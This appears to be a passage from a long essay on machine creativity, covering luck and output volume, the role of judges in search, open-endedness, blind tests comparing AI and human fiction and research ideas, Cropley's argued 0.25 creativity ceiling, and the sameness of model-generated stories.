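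So a machine that wrote only songs of top-five quality would have missed the top five in popularity about half the time. Quality can increase a song's success only so much, though human songwriters face the same limit. The experiment doesn't show how a song far better than all the others would do, since the researchers chose only songs by unknown bands.

Luck also seems to matter in science. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For somebody who publishes 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the biggest hit, including the first and the last. Their model gives the number of citations a paper receives as

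$$c = Qp$$

Here $p$ is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. $Q$ is the scientist's ability to turn an idea into an influential paper, and it stays roughly constant throughout a career. Luck determines which of a scientist's papers does best, but a scientist with twice the $Q$ can expect twice the citations for each paper. The model gives no reason to think $Q$ couldn't be well above the human range.

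### The value of many attempts

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes creative work as variation and selection, building on an idea that Donald Campbell published in 1960. Creators produce many variants without knowing which will work, then they or other people keep the best ones. Simonton also argues that a creator's number of successes is roughly proportional to their total output, so the people with the most masterpieces also tend to have the most failures.

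As in the search for proofs, this favours whoever can make the most attempts. A novelist who writes ten books, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming a classic, has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of writing at least one. A machine whose books each had a tenth of that chance, 0.5%, would match the novelist after about 102 books, and after 1,000 it would have a 99.3% chance of at least one classic.

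A thousand novels by one model might not be independent, because they could share the same faults. A bigger difficulty is finding the classics, since there would be only about five and few people would read the other 995. Even a good book can't become a classic if nobody reads it, and a novel takes hours to read, whereas Music Lab's participants could sample a song in minutes.

### Who picks the winners?

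A programmer can treat any creative task as a search, in which one procedure proposes work and another judges it. Scott Aaronson remarked that if P equalled NP, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart. His remark assumes that a computer program could judge a symphony quickly. Without such a program, a fast search algorithm would have no criterion for selecting one.

Boden, in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, predicted that generating new ideas would be easier for machines than evaluating them. Her examples include Jape, a program that made punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Children generally found jokes from joke books funnier than Jape's, but the difference vanished once riddles from Jape's least successful templates were removed. The joke books had an unfair advantage because their writers had already discarded their own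 bad jokes.

The formula for embryo selection also shows how much a good judge helps. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the draft a judge scores highest out of $n$ will on average be $m_n r$ standard deviations better than a typical one. Here $m_n$ has the same values as before, and $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and real quality.

| Drafts | Poor judge ($r = 0.3$) | Good judge ($r = 0.7$) | Perfect judge ($r = 1$) |
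|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 3.40 | 4.86 |

A good judge choosing from ten drafts does better than a poor judge choosing from a thousand. Real results may be worse than the table's, because a machine that searches hard for high scores may find drafts that score well only because of the judge's mistakes.

The table also treats "real quality" as fixed, but Boden points out that people ignored or criticised even Bach, Mozart and Donne in some periods. A machine that had learned today's taste perfectly might reject work that later audiences would admire, as buyers in van Gogh's lifetime rejected his paintings. People share this weakness, but they have the advantage of being the audience. A comedian can notice what makes her laugh, while a machine has to infer what people find funny from what they have written or how they respond.

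### Searching without a goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that a fixed goal can be a bad guide even when progress towards it is easy to judge. In an experiment they published in 2011, simulated robots evolved to find their way through a maze. When the program favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, it solved the hardest maze in 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near the exit. It succeeded in 39 of 40 when it favoured robots that finished somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit.

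Stanley and Lehman think that great discoveries usually depend on stepping stones that look nothing like the final result. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, Stanley found a picture of a car among the descendants of an alien face. Someone trying to breed a car would probably have discarded the alien.

A maze has a limited number of places to go, however, while nearly every new arrangement of words is gibberish. A machine that pursued novelty alone would therefore never write a decent novel. On Picbreeder, human visitors chose which images to develop further.

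Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to define the kind of novelty that matters. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of works and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting work number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ works. The system is novel if there is always something less predictable to come, so that for every $T > t$ there is a later $T'$ with

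$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps, so that whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system that meets both conditions is open-ended. AlphaGo was open-ended during its training because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. A television that shows random static isn't open-ended, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about static. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't either, because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

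So far, such systems have either been narrow or stopped producing surprises. AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, produced less and less that was new after about a month. Hughes and colleagues argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended either, because their training data was fixed and an observer who had learned all of it would eventually stop being surprised by their output. That argument is weaker for a model that can run experiments or test its ideas with a proof checker, because the results may not be in its training data.

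Under this definition, whether a machine is open-ended also depends on the observer. An engineering student might learn something from an aircraft design that a mouse couldn't understand and a superintelligent alien would find uninteresting. If people could no longer follow a machine's work, the machine would stop being open-ended for them, even if other machines kept learning from it.

The definition still requires a judge. The observer decides which features of a work are worth predicting, and for Hughes and colleagues that choice determines what counts as interesting. They warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems. As one remedy, they suggest using language models to select the interesting results, since these models have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting. Such a model could discard gibberish with little computation,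 but it would probably be least reliable at judging work unlike anything in its training data. Boden thought the ultimate vindication of machine creativity would be a program whose ideas at first perplexed or even repelled people, and which then persuaded them that the ideas were valuable.

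## How good is machine creative work compared with the best human work?

Boden's ultimate test, in which a program wins people over to ideas that at first repelled them, could take decades. Blind tests, in which readers compare pieces without knowing which ones a machine wrote, are much quicker. Readers now often prefer the machine's pieces, even to work by professional writers. But most of these tests use texts that take only a few minutes to read, and the human writers are seldom the best in their field.

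### Blind tests of short fiction

In a study reported in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant one of six short stories. Three came from established literary journals, and ChatGPT 4.0 wrote the other three on similar themes. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. LiFO's *Έρευνα* puts the sample at 1,682 adults. It also reports that when another 905 tried to identify which of two stories a person had written, about 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in another. With only three stories on each side, the preference may be due more to the particular stories than to a general difference between human and machine writing.

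*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer result. People scored human and AI stories about equally on most of eleven aspects of creativity. The only significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher.

In March 2026, a New York Times quiz compared writing by Claude Opus 4.5 with five passages by well-known authors. An updated version of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. The essay *Problems with AI prose* reports that readers split evenly between the AI text and a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*.

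Claude had a large advantage, though. The newspaper gave it each human passage and asked for its own version, so the human author had already supplied the subject. AI had also picked the human passages, and the blogger mleddy thought some were not especially good (*AI or Humans?*, 2026). FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

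The best evidence on longer texts comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared professional and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments (68%) under close reading. They preferred it in 19 of 30 under ordinary, immersive reading, which could be chance. A translator doesn't have to invent a plot, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could write a good novel.

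In an earlier test, in August 2025, the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by well-known or award-winning authors. The 964 voters preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence (2025) kept the authors' individual scores private. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, cited in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), reported that people couldn't tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably.

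### Trained writers against a model trained on one author

In a more careful experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

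For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the passage the excerpt was meant to imitate. The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers prefer the AI excerpt with probability $p$, their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human, so that

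$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI won about 74% of comparisons. Converting all the ratios gives the share of comparisons that the AI won:

| Readers | What they judged | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Writing quality | 57% | 70% |
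| General readers | Match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning the AI reversed the trained writers' verdict, though their preference for it on writing quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that some of the writers began to doubt their own judgment after learning that they had chosen AI writing.

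The human excerpts came from talented writers early in their careers, who were paid $75 an excerpt to imitate other authors. The judges were not asked to compare the AI's excerpts with the originals by Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. So the experiment shows that a 2024 model could beat promising professionals at short imitations, but not that it could match the authors they were imitating. Much stronger models have appeared since, though.

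### Research ideas before and after the work

Machines do worse when specialists judge research ideas. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven experienced reviewers assessed 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were research proposals by six language models, and half were papers that computer scientists published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success.

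The comparison favours the humans because researchers had already carried out the work in the papers, and because ideas that fail often never become papers. The test was also hardly blind in practice, since the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, although they suspected 39% of the real papers too. Most of the models were small or cheap, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals still scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but there were only 16 of them.

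*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. Reviewers then judged the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

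| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the ranking reversed. But with only 43 ideas, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The results are therefore better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were better.

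The ideas came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which 79 experts reviewed proposals by 49 researchers and by the AI system. The AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. Most of the researchers had thought of their idea on the spot. On average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI ideas were compared with experts' ordinary ideas rather than their best.

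*IdeaTaste* comes closest to a repeat with 2026 models, but nobody carried out its proposals. AI settled hundreds of open problems in 2026, which shows that a machine's ideas can work, though people had chosen those problems.

### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists also use short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten words with meanings as different as possible, and a program measures how far apart they are. "Galaxy, velvet, hurricane" scores higher than "cat, dog, hamster".

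GPT-4 beat the average person on this task in a large study in *Scientific Reports*, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. But The Debrief reports that the top half of the human participants outscored every model, and that the top tenth did so especially clearly.

That comparison sets a higher standard for the models than it seems to, because the researchers chose the top groups by their scores on the same test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth is at about the 96th. A model could therefore beat three-quarters of all people and still score below the top half's average. An earlier study, *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023), found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same task. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality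 in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) suggests that such studies probably conflict because their methods differ.

A high score would not show much creativity, because a program that picked ten words at random from a dictionary might do quite well.

### Is there a ceiling at 0.25?

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that language models can never be as creative as the best people. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. Cropley starts from the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both novel and effective, and multiplies the two. A likely word fits its context, so he equates effectiveness with the word's probability $p$. An unlikely word is novel, so novelty is $1 - p$. Creativity is then

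$$C = p(1-p)$$

If "mat" has a probability of 0.9 after "the cat sat on the" and "theorem" has a probability of 0.001, "mat" scores 0.09 and "theorem" scores about 0.001. The highest possible score is 0.25, when $p = 0.5$. ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can’t Match Our Wildest Ideas* reports this as a cap on a scale from 0 to 1, and the abstract of Cropley's paper, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, places this cap at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity.

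The algebra is correct, but the formula doesn't measure creativity. The murderer's name in a detective story can be very improbable and still exactly right, which makes it both highly novel and highly effective, yet the formula would score it near zero. The formula would also limit people. If a language model assigned probabilities to the words of *Hamlet*, no word would score above 0.25.

The result also depends on scoring one word at a time. If a sentence has twenty words that each have a probability of 0.5, every word gets the maximum score, but the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million and scores about 0.000001. A novel scored as a whole would get practically zero, whoever wrote it. Most of what is new in a good story is how its parts fit together, and an original plot can be told entirely in likely words.

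Cropley's argument assumes that the model's own probabilities are the only measure of what works. Sampling less likely words still relies on that measure, though Chen and Ding found that it raised most models' scores on the word task and made their answers less stable. The assumption no longer holds when a system searches among many drafts, because a separate judge can reward an improbable draft for being good. Developers can also train the model on drafts that succeeded, which makes once-unlikely choices more likely. In mathematics, a proof checker can test whether a draft is correct.

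Automatic judges of fiction are unreliable. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing ones tend to prefer AI stories to human stories that people had chosen, and that a judge trained on people's preferences did better. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation*, an AI judge gave every AI story full marks for originality. Research ideas are also hard for AI to judge. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons between machine-generated ideas, and the best of 14 AI judges agreed with them on overall quality about 73% of the time. *HindSight* (2026) found that ideas an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later published research.

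Ordinary training can also make models' writing duller, which gives Cropley's conclusion some support. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that the training after a model's initial stage makes its stories more predictable, but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, a model may recognise good writing that it would seldom produce unaided.

Cropley says that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture whose ideas are "not tied to past statistical patterns" (University of South Australia, 2025). He might count a model combined with search and outside feedback as such an architecture. He could then keep the formula, but it would not apply to the systems that developers build.

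### Better stories that are more alike

A machine's pieces may each be good and still be much alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though readers as a group ended up with less variety.

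In a later experiment, people thought up toys made from a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others (Axios, *Study*, 2025). Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different models' creative answers also resemble one another, so switching between models may not add much variety.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) measured this for whole stories. For each story, an automatic method picked which of two others was more similar. For most models, it chose a story by the same model 80% to 90% of the time, while for human stories it chose another human story 30.8% of the time. The gap is partly because many different people wrote the human stories, whereas each model is in effect a single author. But if millions of people use the same few models, this is also the relevant comparison for readers.

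Research ideas show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

Repetition weakens one of a machine's main advantages, its ability to make many attempts. When Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. If the quality of ideas followed a bell curve and a perfect judge picked the best one, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.7 for the best of 200.

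Better instructions can restore much of the variety. In *IdeaTaste*, the model K2 Horizon scored 49 out of 100 for the diversity of its ideas about machine learning systems when it chose its own topics. When the researchers assigned topics and let later copies see earlier proposals, it scored 84.6, almost level with the human papers' 85.0. But its proposals came only slightly closer to the ideas that researchers went on to publish in 2026. Its score for matching those papers rose from 0.9 to 1.3 out of 100, while the papers scored 13.6 when compared with one another.

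### What a blind test cannot measure

Blind tests favor writing that people like immediately. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly justified their choices by how clear and easy to follow a passage was, while trained writers discussed voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. A difficult book that changed how later authors write might well lose a five-minute comparison with something easier to read. Such influence takes decades to appear, and language models have been writing publishable fiction for much less time than that.

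A test that tells a model whom to imitate also cannot show whether it could start a new genre. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories differ recognisably from human ones in their narrative choices, even after the researchers removed differences of style. Those choices could be the start of a new kind of fiction or just habits. They would count as a genre only if other writers adopted them and readers kept wanting more such stories.

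Publishing is a tougher test than a quiz, but its results are hard to interpret because authors can hide their use of AI. *StoryScope* reports that a detection program flagged nearly 20% of 14,000 sampled self-published Amazon novels as largely machine-written. This shows that such books are common, but it doesn't measure their quality. Readers suspected that AI had written three of the five winning entries in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. A detector's result supported this, but the publisher's own check was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. If the suspicions are right, machine-written stories have already beaten the work of many ambitious writers.

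Blind tests also hide the author, who may be part of what readers value. Someone who reads a prisoner's memoir wants to know what a real person went through, so better prose would not make up for the memoir being invented. This limits machines but not people, regardless of how well the machines write.

It is less clear how much authorship labels affect ratings of fiction. The Villanova participants gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, regardless of who wrote them. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72 and those labelled as AI 4.52, but the study had only about 250 readers, too few to detect a difference that small.
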